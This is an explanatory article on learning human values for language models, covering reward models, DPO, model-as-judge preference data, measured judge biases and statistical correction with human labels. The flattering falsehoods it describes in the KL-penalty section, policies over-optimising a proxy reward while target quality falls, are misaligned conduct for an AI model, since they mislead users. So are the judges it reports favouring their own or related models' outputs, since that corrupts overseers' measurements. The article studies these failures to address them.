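# Learning human values from synthetic preferences, selected human ratings and objective signals

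## Target values, ratings and proxies

Value learning is the problem of building AI systems that find out what people value and then act on it. Nobody knows how to write human values down as a program. An engineer can write a test for whether a sorting function works, but not for whether an apology sounds sincere. Developers therefore train language models on human judgements of their outputs, such as which answer is better, which summary misleads or which refusal was needless. Careful judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and a model produces far more text than people could read. One approach is to have other models supply most of the judgements, ask people to judge the cases where their answers would improve the model most, and ground the training in results that a machine can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The system then learns from proxies for human values,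 and it can end up pursuing those proxies instead of the values themselves.

### From utility functions to ratings

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding what it does. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected that such an agent's goal is to collect reward, which is not a human goal, and proposed a "value learner" instead. According to GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Value Learning*, this agent holds a pool of possible utility functions (each assigns numbers to outcomes) and a probability for each, which it revises as it observes more. It then picks the action with the best average result across the pool.

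Averaging over the possibilities can change a robot's decision. Suppose a household robot assigns an 80% probability to a box of old letters being rubbish and 20% to the owner treasuring it. Keeping rubbish has a loss of 1, burning treasured letters has a loss of 100, and the other outcomes have no loss. The expected loss is 20 for burning the box and 0.8 for keeping it, so the robot keeps it. A robot that acted only on the most likely possibility would burn it.

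Dewey's design must be given a rule for what counts as evidence about the utility function. Inverse reinforcement learning uses behaviour as the evidence and infers the reward that would explain it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind most chat assistants, uses ratings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) groups the two methods together because both rely on the assumption that a reward function models human preferences well. Standard RLHF is simpler than Dewey's proposal. It fits one reward function to the ratings and optimises that, which makes it closer to the robot with the single best guess.

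Developers want training to serve a target, which is the considered judgements or values of the people concerned. Two steps separate that target from the training. The first is a rating, which is somebody's report of the target, given at one moment and under one set of instructions. The second is a proxy, the measurable stand-in for the target that training optimises. It is usually a model fitted to ratings.

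*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows how far a rating can be from a considered judgement. In its experiment, AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a model. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before discussion, barely above chance, and 68% for revised ratings that the researchers held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal, and a proxy fitted to the first round would have learned those misreadings too. Agreement was always measured between researchers from different pairs, so the gain is not just partners persuading each other, though part of it comes from dropping ratings that people felt unsure about.

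A gold label is a rating that researchers treat as the reference for the target, usually because a careful expert gave it.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Most ratings are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better response. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the longer answer. The label records that choice but not the reason for it, which might have been the name, the advice to check a source or the fuller sentence.

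The usual way to turn such labels into scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden reward r and supposes that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the difference is 1 and raters should choose A about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so a single reward has no meaning without another to compare it with.

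A 73% majority can also arise because every rater leans mildly towards A, or because 73 raters in 100 strongly prefer A and the other 27 just as strongly prefer B. The basic model treats the two cases alike because it assumes that all raters share one reward function, plus noise. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, adds that preferences change during and after labelling and depend on how the question is framed, and that one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste together.

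A reward model extends these scores to responses that nobody has rated. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to the raters' labels. They usually adjust the whole network. If they adjusted only the new layer, this would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the network's internal summaries of the two responses (4,096 numbers each in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA).

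### Training the policy

The reward model now replaces the raters. The model being trained, called the policy, defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A training algorithm samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and makes high-scoring responses more likely. But the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training pairs, and strong optimisation moves the policy away from such text, towards responses the reward model overrates.

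The standard restraint is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training maximises

average reward − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and τ sets the price of moving away. The divergence measures how much likelier the policy's responses have become than they were under π₀, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over what the policy now writes. The best policy under this objective has a simple form: multiply each response's starting probability by e^(r/τ) and rescale so that the total is 1. Take two responses that start out equally likely, with rewards 2 and 1. At τ = 1 the policy ends up choosing between them 73 to 27. At τ = 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000 to 1.

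The penalty limits how far the model moves from the starting model, but the model can make more errors without moving far. If the starting model produced some flattering falsehood once in twenty tries, making it the answer every time would give a divergence of only ln 20, about 3. If the reward model overrates flattery by enough, the extra reward will outweigh the penalty. Over-optimisation, where the proxy score rises while the target score falls, can therefore happen with the penalty in place.

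Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. It runs the formula for the best policy backwards. If the best policy is the starting policy times e^(r/τ), then the reward of a response is τ · ln(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, which leaves

r(A) − r(B) = τ · [ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))]

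Developers put this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the policy directly to make the observed labels likely. DPO is much simpler to run, but it still assumes one hidden score and needs labels just as much. Liu and colleagues judge that an explicit reward model can still be better when labels are scarce or the assumptions fit badly.

### Verifiable rewards

Some tasks need no raters. A checker runs a program's tests, or compares a calculation's final line with the known answer, and returns 1 or 0. Developers have used such verifiable rewards to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. This removes most of the noise of human labels, but on a hard problem nearly every attempt scores 0, so the policy has little to learn from.

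Even where a checker exists, it can verify only a narrow part of a response. In one of Lambert's examples, a model is asked to describe the ocean in lowercase letters. A line of code can confirm the lowercase but can't grade the description. No test settles which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. Checkers can't assess research judgement either. Baig and colleagues point to work that forecasts the risks of future AI systems, and to the detection of deception, which depends on attributing beliefs and intentions to a model. A result that might show which of two research proposals is better arrives only after somebody has spent the time on one of them.

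### Different values behind the same ratings

Collecting more ratings may never determine the values behind them, because different values can produce the same evidence. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), a shopper called Ben takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the can. Knowing that Ben hates anchovies would favour the second explanation, but that knowledge has to come from evidence other than this choice.

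Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could produce that behaviour whatever the reward. So even perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every situation is not enough to determine their reward function.

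Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not reliably reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation, and found that the simplest candidates were absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves that way. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wanted everything they did, including their mistakes. Worse, any explanation can be reversed with almost no change in length. A person who pursues good things fairly well behaves exactly like someone who hates those things and is fairly bad at avoiding them.

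The first theorem is close to trivial, as the paper acknowledges, and the paper argues for but does not prove its claim that the true account of a person is longer than the absurd ones. Even so, it seems right to conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and how they go wrong, and that observation alone cannot supply them. Giving ratings is a kind of behaviour, so RLHF needs these assumptions too. One is built into the Bradley–Terry formula, which treats raters' errors as random and less frequent when the difference between two answers is large. If hurried raters regularly prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the formula treats their mistake as a preference for confidence.

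A condolence letter is a more ordinary example of the problem. Two hypothetical value functions, Comfort and Candour, both give full marks to a program that passes its tests and to a correct sum. Somebody writes to a friend whose brother has died after years of estrangement. Both functions favour spelling the brother's name correctly and getting the funeral date right. Letter A recalls happy times and omits the quarrel, while letter B mentions the quarrel and says that grief can include anger. Comfort gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, and Candour gives the reverse.

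A million preference pairs from mathematics and programming do not change the odds between the two functions, because both assign the same probability to every label. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a single vote for A when comparing the letters multiplies the odds in favour of Comfort by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. Ten independent votes that split eight to two for A multiply them by about 400.

Those ten votes have another possible explanation. The raters might value candour but have skimmed the letters and picked the one that reads more smoothly. More quick votes would not show which explanation is right. A slower judgement from someone who has thought about the friend reading the letter might, provided that slow judgements are closer to people's values than quick ones. Defining the target as *considered* judgement makes that assumption explicit.

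### The cost of careful judgement

Slow judgements take too long to collect in bulk for training. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) was an early description of this problem. If it takes five hours of fact-checking to find the errors in a video lecture, nobody can assemble millions of such evaluations. They proposed collecting many quick judgements and a few slow ones, then predicting the missing slow ones. More than 800 people supplied about 25,000 judgements on two tasks, making rough numerical estimates and judging whether political statements were true. On the estimation task, each person answered within 15 seconds and could then revise the answer twice, first for another 60 seconds and then for another 180.

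The quick answers helped predict the slow ones. On the estimation task, always guessing 50% gave a mean squared error of 0.138 on held-out slow judgements. The best simple method reduced this to 0.114 with 97% of the slow judgements in the training data hidden, and to 0.098 with all of them available. But Evans and colleagues called their dataset a poor testing ground because three extra minutes changed people's answers less than hoped, and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. They also asked researchers how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, a question of taste, but too few volunteers answered.

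The scale of training has made the shortage worse. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) trained models directly on scores from a stronger model, used in place of a human expert, and needed up to roughly 100,000 scored samples. At ten minutes a sample, a human expert would need more than eight years of full-time work to score that many. Lambert says a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000 and that much of the data in the first batches is thrown away.

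Three remedies address the shortage. A language model can act as judge and label most of the pairs. This synthetic preference data is cheap but reflects the judge's biases. Human raters can concentrate on the comparisons that would teach the learner most, such as two letters of condolence rather than two answers to another sum. Developers can also ground the judge's opinions in verifiable signals, so that an answer that fails its tests does not win because it is appealingly written.

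The remedies can be combined in one loop. The policy writes several responses to each prompt. A checker scores the responses that can be tested, and the judge compares the rest. A selection rule, called the acquisition function, picks a few comparisons for a careful human expert to label, and these labels are used to correct the judge. The corrected judgements and the test results form the proxy, and the policy trains against it under a KL penalty. The expert periodically rates a fresh sample of responses. If those ratings fall while the proxy score rises, training pauses until new expert labels have been used to correct the proxy. Ye and Benton built such a loop around a model judge and scarce expert feedback, and tried several rules for choosing which samples the expert should see. Their tasks were writing short stories and planning alignment experiments, which have no test, so their loop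 ran without a checker.

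## Preference data written by models

Synthetic preference data consists of preference pairs whose labels, and usually responses, come from models instead of people. Developers collect prompts, generate several responses to each with one or more models, and use a judge model to pick the better response under stated principles. They then train on the resulting pairs as they would with human labels, through a reward model or directly with DPO.

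Training can only reward behaviour that appears among the sampled responses. If every draft of a condolence letter leaves out a quarrel, no judge can reward candour about it. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, describes a trade-off over which model writes the responses. A stronger model writes good responses that developers can reuse, but the model being trained then learns from text it would rarely produce itself. Sampling from the model being trained avoids this mismatch, but it takes more computing, and weak samples can make training unstable.

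In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave a model acting as judge a Reddit post, two summaries of it and an instruction to answer "1" or "2". They recorded the probability the model assigned to each digit, which carries more information than the digit alone. Because judges often favour a response for its position, they asked again with the order reversed and averaged each summary's two probabilities. If summary A gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the reward model learns to predict 0.65 for it instead of 1.

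### Constitutional AI, RLAIF and UltraFeedback

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI developer Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI*, where it replaced human labels for harmlessness but not the 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles. A model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. In one example, the model first recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then explained in its revision that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. After four rounds of revision per prompt, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

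The fine-tuned model then wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts, and another model chose the less harmful one, again following a randomly chosen principle. The researchers combined these labels with the human helpfulness labels, fitted a reward model to them and used it to train the policy. Crowdworkers judged the result less harmful than a model trained on human harmlessness labels. Part of that advantage came from a change of instructions, because the crowdworkers in this test were told to rate evasive answers below those that explained an objection, whereas the other model's human labels were collected when raters rewarded evasion. Changing a principle is much easier than collecting those labels again, which was one reason for trying the method.

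Lee and colleagues, at Google, made the first direct comparison of preference labels from models and from people. They used Bai and colleagues' term for training on model labels, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The largest PaLM 2 model labelled the pairs and the smallest served as the policy. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, against 73% for a policy trained on human labels. When evaluators compared the two trained policies directly, they chose each equally often. Results for helpful dialogue were just as close, but evaluators rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers to risky prompts harmless, against 76% for the policy trained on human labels.

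The researchers estimated that a label cost $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person, at 2023 prices. For the human figure, they assumed a cloud labelling service and about 300 words of reading, and they left out the cost of training raters or hiring experts. At those rates, 182,831 labels would cost about $11,000 from a model and $122,000 from people.

Open-source developers had little preference data until *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 instead of human annotators to rate answers in general conversation. For each of 63,967 prompts, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It saw all four answers together, along with a written standard for each score, and had to give reasons. The pool included large and small models from the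 same families, so that a family's style would not always coincide with high quality.

UltraFeedback contains about 340,000 pairs, nearly three times as many as the largest human dataset that Cui and colleagues compared it with. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted human choices in four other datasets 66.8% of the time on average. Adding existing open datasets, most of them human-labelled, raised this to 71.0%, so the human labels still contributed something that GPT-4's did not.

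Most developers do not disclose their training data (Li, Sun et al., *Preference Leakage*, 2025), so current practice is easiest to see in open models. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3, released in 2024, uses 271,000 prompts. Large models answer them, GPT-4o scores the answers, and DPO trains on pairs made up of the best answer to each prompt and a worse one. In mid-2025, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al.) still treated this as the leading open recipe and put the cost of GPT-4o's labels at about $10,000. Song's 2026 survey describes a general shift from human raters to model judges, as well as more elaborate setups where several different judges vote, debate or pass their conflicts to another model.

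### Labels implied by construction

Developers can also make preference pairs without a judge. They take one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and label the stronger model's response as better. Some labels will be wrong, because the weaker model sometimes writes the better answer, but most should be right.

Geng and colleagues found that training on preference pairs can improve a policy even when neither response in a pair is better than what the policy already writes. Their clearest demonstration used a toy measure, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, wrote 5.9 on average. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average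 to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left the original average almost unchanged. The policy learned the direction of the difference between the answers, and nothing in the data limited how far it moved in that direction.

The effect on general ability was much smaller. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers over those of a 3B model from the same family, and its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it on reversed labels lowered it to 63.2.

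"The Delta Learning Hypothesis" describes a version of Tülu 3's preference data made without large models or GPT-4o. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, which cut the computing needed to generate the data to about 6% of the original. The model trained on this data matched Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks. The preferred answers had to be roughly as good as those of the model being trained. Above that level, the size of the quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers mattered most.

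Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the result for logistic regression. Two weak teachers can each mislead a student, while training on the difference between them still moves the student in the right direction. One explanation is that errors common to both teachers cancel when training compares them. Training still rewards any errors that only the stronger teacher makes.

Using model size to label preferences has a serious limitation for learning values. A 3-billion-parameter model is usually better at arithmetic than a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, so size is a reasonable label for arithmetic, but it does not show which model's condolence letter is closer to what a grieving friend would want. Most of the benchmarks in these experiments tested knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, and strong results on them are weak evidence about matters of taste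 or ethics.

### Models that label their own outputs

The policy and the judge can be the same model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them when prompted as a judge, and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. The improved model then repeats the process. Both its answers and its judging improved over the rounds, although the gains are likely to level off in realistic use, according to the paper. Lee and colleagues got a similar result using one model as both the starting policy and the source of scores from 1 to 10. In helpful dialogue, people preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's 66% of the time.

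A model can improve without new information. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Setting r = ln π and τ = 1 in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. A model that gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40% moves to 69% and 31% after one round, 84% and 16% after two, and 96% and 4% after three.

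This helps when the model's most likely answer is usually right but the model often samples a different one. In reasoning tasks, according to the same paper, rewards of this kind have sometimes outperformed trained reward models. But the calculation is the same when the most likely answer is wrong. A model that writes the comforting letter 60% of the time would write it 96% of the time after three rounds, regardless of what the people concerned would choose.

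### The case for replacing human raters

The argument for replacing human raters altogether has three premises: model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, the remaining errors average out over many labels, and written principles specify which values the judges should apply. If all three were true, human labels would add little for their cost.

The evidence for the first premise is fairly good. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers to 80 two-part questions. GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, and they agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties, which make up about a third of the votes and include every pair on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was reversed. With ties included, agreement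 falls to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice. Cui and colleagues also counted ties and found 60% agreement between GPT-4 and individual annotators, and 55% to 58% between pairs of annotators.

A similar comparison by Lee and colleagues is less convincing. Their judge matched human labels on 78% of summary pairs, and earlier work had found that people agreed with each other on 73% to 77%. But they tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident, which are probably easier. With their best prompts, the judge's agreement with human labels was 69% for helpful dialogue and 72% for harmlessness.

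Agreement also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Zheng and colleagues found that it rose from about 70% when two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better. Two responses sampled from the same policy are often close in quality, so the lower figure is probably more relevant to training.

Even if a model judge agreed with people as often as they agree with each other, that would not establish the second premise. Suppose each person picks the better answer 90% of the time and people err independently. Two people then agree on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A judge that is right 90% of the time also agrees with each person 82% of the time, even if all its mistakes fall on pairs where the worse answer is longer. A majority vote of 25 people would almost always be right, but asking a judge with this bias 25 times would leave the same tenth of the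 pairs wrong.

Random errors and consistent biases also affect the rewards differently. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by a reward difference of 1, so that careful raters choose A 73% of the time, and B is 300 words longer. If careless raters flip one label in five at random, A wins 64% of the votes, and enough labels will still show that A is better. If a judge instead flips no labels at random but adds 0.5 to the reward for every extra 100 words, B gains 1.5, the difference becomes −0.5, and A wins only 38%. The measured share will typically be within 5 points of 38% with 100 labels and within half a point with 10,000, so more labels make the estimate more precise without moving it toward 73%. A reward model fitted to many such labels would learn that 200 extra words are worth as much as A's entire real advantage over B.

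Averaging a judge's verdicts can remove the variation between samples, but not the tendencies that all the samples share, and experiments with repeated judging are consistent with this. Lee and colleagues sampled 16 separate explanations from the judge for each pair and averaged its verdicts. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% for a single most-likely explanation to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how randomly they sampled. Using 16 explanations instead of 4 changed agreement by at most 0.4 points.

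Averages can also hide large errors. Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on their trained model with people's verdicts on the same 266 pairs. The average win rates were close, at 67% from GPT-4 and 64% from people. But GPT-4's figure was 11 points lower than the human one on one set of questions and 15 points higher on another. A policy trained on those verdicts could learn both errors, because it can behave differently on different kinds of prompt. A small set of human ratings can help measure and correct such errors. Liu and colleagues cite 2026 work on combining plentiful biased labels with a few good ones.

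People sometimes disagree about which answer is better without any of them being wrong. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate how many people in ten would prefer each of two answers. A widely used reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when a question had one correct answer, and at 0.57 when it had several. The researchers then collected ten votes per training pair from Llama 3 70B and trained the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the votes were lopsided. This raised the correlation of 0.57 to 0.63. The test had only 150 pairs, and ten samples from one model are a poor substitute for ten people with different values.

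Written principles clearly have some influence. Bai and colleagues found that overtrained policies became preachy and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their answers. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. But they found that using more principles made the revised answers more varied without raising their harmlessness scores.

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of written criteria more directly. Replacing a one-line request for the better summary with detailed definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage raised the judge's agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.4%. Similar changes to the dialogue prompts moved agreement by less than a percentage point in either direction. Most of the judge's standards had evidently come from its earlier training.

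Under one of Bai and colleagues' principles, the judge picks the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Such a person might write either of the two condolence letters, so the judge's choice between comfort and candour depends on its training, which settled the matter in some way that nobody wrote down. Rubrics leave less to the judge by breaking a principle into specific criteria, but somebody still has to choose those criteria.

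### Measured biases

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured 12 biases with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. They started from pairs of answers that people had labelled and changed something irrelevant to quality. To test for a length preference, for example, they had a model make the worse answer longer and the better one shorter. In other tests they added a false claim that 90% of people preferred the worse answer, reversed the order of the answers, or put a statement such as "I am black" before the better answer. A stronger model checked the rewritten pairs and discarded those where the better answer no longer seemed better, so the benchmark depends partly on that model's judgement.

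The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. The table gives this share in per cent for eight of the 18 judges. The last two are reward models that score each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot affect them.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Position | Race cue | All biases tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 9.6 | 12.7 | 10.2 |
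| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 9.1 | 25.5 | 12.3 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0 | 12.2 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 45.8 | 29.5 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 52.8 | 21.7 | 35.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5 | 20.4 | – | 21.1 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 | 30.8 | 40.4 | – | 55.0 | 25.0 |

The stronger general-purpose models do much better than GPT-3.5, but none has bias rates close to zero, and their weaknesses differ. A developer who chose o4-mini for its low position bias would get a judge that reversed 30% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer was longer. The newest judges in the test date from 2025, so the rates for later models may well be lower.

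Accuracy on ordinary pairs is not a reliable guide either. Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on a large, carefully filtered set of preferences, and another 8-billion-parameter reward model both scored 83% before the changes. The changes reversed 11% of Skywork's correct verdicts and 23% of the other model's.

These rates somewhat overstate the bias of the best judges, because a judge that changes verdicts at random also loses some correct ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points, from 84% to 82%. GPT-3.5 changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell from 69% to 48%. For the Skywork model in the table, the two counts were close enough that chance could explain the difference.

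Position bias is the easiest bias to reduce, because developers can present each pair in both orders, though this doubles the number of queries. It was severe in older and smaller judges. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 56% of cases, almost always the second. The largest did so in 18% of cases, usually choosing the first.

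Length is harder to deal with because longer answers are sometimes better, and people favour length too. Lee and colleagues estimated how often people would have preferred the trained policies' summaries to the starting model's if all summaries had been equally long. This adjustment lowered the win rate from 71% to 59% for RLAIF and from 73% to 61% for RLHF, so human labels would not have removed the preference for length.

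Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 whether judges favour their own writing, which JudgeBiasBench does not test. They found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25% higher. They could not tell whether the judges were favouring their own writing, because the judges also favoured some other models and the data were limited.

Li and colleagues studied a less visible version, which they call preference leakage. A judge may favour a model trained on outputs from the judge itself, from a model descended from the judge, or from another model in the same family. To measure the simplest case, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare the resulting models' answers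 head to head.

The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds the average of its win rates under both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher's student 40%, the score is 20%. Across the two student models and two sets of questions, the scores ranged from 18% to 37% for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 13% to 25% for Llama and Gemini, and from −1.5% to 2.3% for GPT-4o and Llama.

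Leakage increased with the share of synthetic data in the student's training and was worst for the smallest students, which may learn a teacher's format and phrasing more readily than its abilities. It was also stronger on subjective questions, where no test can reveal the error. If a developer trains a policy on one model's answers and then uses the same model to measure progress, part of the measured improvement may only be that the policy has become more like the judge.

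Song lists using a judge from another model family as a remedy. That should help when the two families have different preferences, as GPT-4o and Gemini seem to. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama are harder to interpret. They could mean that neither model favours its own student, or that both favour the same stylistic features, in which case replacing one with the other would leave the bias in place.

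## Correcting model judgements with a small set of human ratings

A sample of human ratings lets developers measure a judge's bias without knowing where it comes from, but only if they compare the ratings with the judge's verdicts on the same pairs. Simply adding the ratings to the training data does very little.

### Why pooling leaves the bias in

Suppose developers want to know how often people prefer responses in style A to those in style B. A judge compares 10,000 pairs and picks A in 70% of them. On a random sample of another 200 pairs from the same source, the judge picks A 68% of the time and people pick it 58% of the time.

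Pooling the 200 human verdicts with the 10,000 model verdicts gives 7,116 votes for A out of 10,200, or 69.8%. Human verdicts make up 2% of the pool, so they remove 2% of the bias. To reduce a 10-point bias to 1 point by pooling, people would have to judge 90% of the pairs.

A reward model or a DPO policy trained on the pool has the same problem, because it fits the mixture of labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) warns that mixing human and AI labels does not generally correct the bias and may reinforce it. Pooling also discards the most useful information in the example, which is that the developers have both a human and a model verdict for 200 pairs.

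### Measuring the gap and subtracting it

The correction uses those 200 pairs to estimate how far the judge is off, then subtracts that amount from the judge's average on the large set:

corrected share = 70% − (68% − 58%) = 60%

Survey statisticians have used estimators of this kind since the 1970s. In machine learning the method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI), after a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. If the 200 pairs are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the judge's expected average error on those pairs equals its average error on the 10,000, and the two cancel.

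A bad judge still makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the judge wrongly favours A on 30 of the 200 pairs (15%), wrongly rejects it on 10 (5%) and agrees with people on the other 160. Score these cases +1, −1 and 0. The average is 0.10, which is the gap, and the variance is 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10² = 0.19. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) then gives

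standard error = √(0.19/200 + 0.70 × 0.30/10,000) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 percentage points. The human labels alone give √(0.58 × 0.42/200), or 3.5 points. So the 95% interval runs from about 54% to 66% with the correction and from 51% to 65% without the judge. The judge's uncorrected 70% has an interval of less than a point either way, which is precise but centred on the wrong number.

Almost all the remaining error comes from the 200 shared pairs, so increasing the number of judge labels from 10,000 to a million would still leave a standard error of 3.1 points.

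Developers can do somewhat better by applying only part of the correction. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human share and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's two averages, which here gives 58% + λ(70% − 68%). Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's and the humans' verdicts vary together. In this example it is about 0.61, which gives an estimate of 59.2% with a standard error of 2.8 points. Without a judge, it would take about 300 human labels to get the same precision.

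The gain depends on the squared correlation ρ² between the judge's verdicts and people's, which is 0 for an uninformative judge and 1 for a perfect one. With unlimited judge labels, the weighted correction makes each human label as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) human labels used alone. In the example, ρ² is 0.35, so each human label is as informative as about 1.5.

The table shows how the gain grows with the judge's accuracy. The 200 shared pairs, the 10,000 others and the 58% human share stay the same, and three quarters of the judge's errors are assumed to favour A.

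| Pairs the judge gets wrong | Standard error, plain correction | Standard error, weighted correction | Human labels giving the same precision as the weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.3 points | 3.5 points | 200 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 3.2 | 230 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 2.8 | 300 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 2.1 | 530 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 950 |

When the judge's error rate is above about 25%, the plain correction is less precise than the human labels alone. The weighted version avoids this by giving a poor judge little weight. Lee and colleagues measured disagreement rates of 22% on summaries and 31% on helpful dialogue. Under the table's assumptions, the weighted version with such a judge would make 200 human labels as precise as about 280 on summaries and 230 on helpful dialogue.

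The correction treats the human ratings as the standard, so it removes only the judge's departures from them. If hurried raters prefer longer answers, the corrected estimate will include that preference. This can still be better than deciding in advance which of the judge's tendencies are mistakes. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), removing a presumed length bias helped on LLMBar, a benchmark where length was unrelated to quality, but hurt on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries where length had a correlation of 0.79 with human quality scores. Subtracting the measured gap between the judge's ratings and human ratings would preserve a preference for length where people share it.

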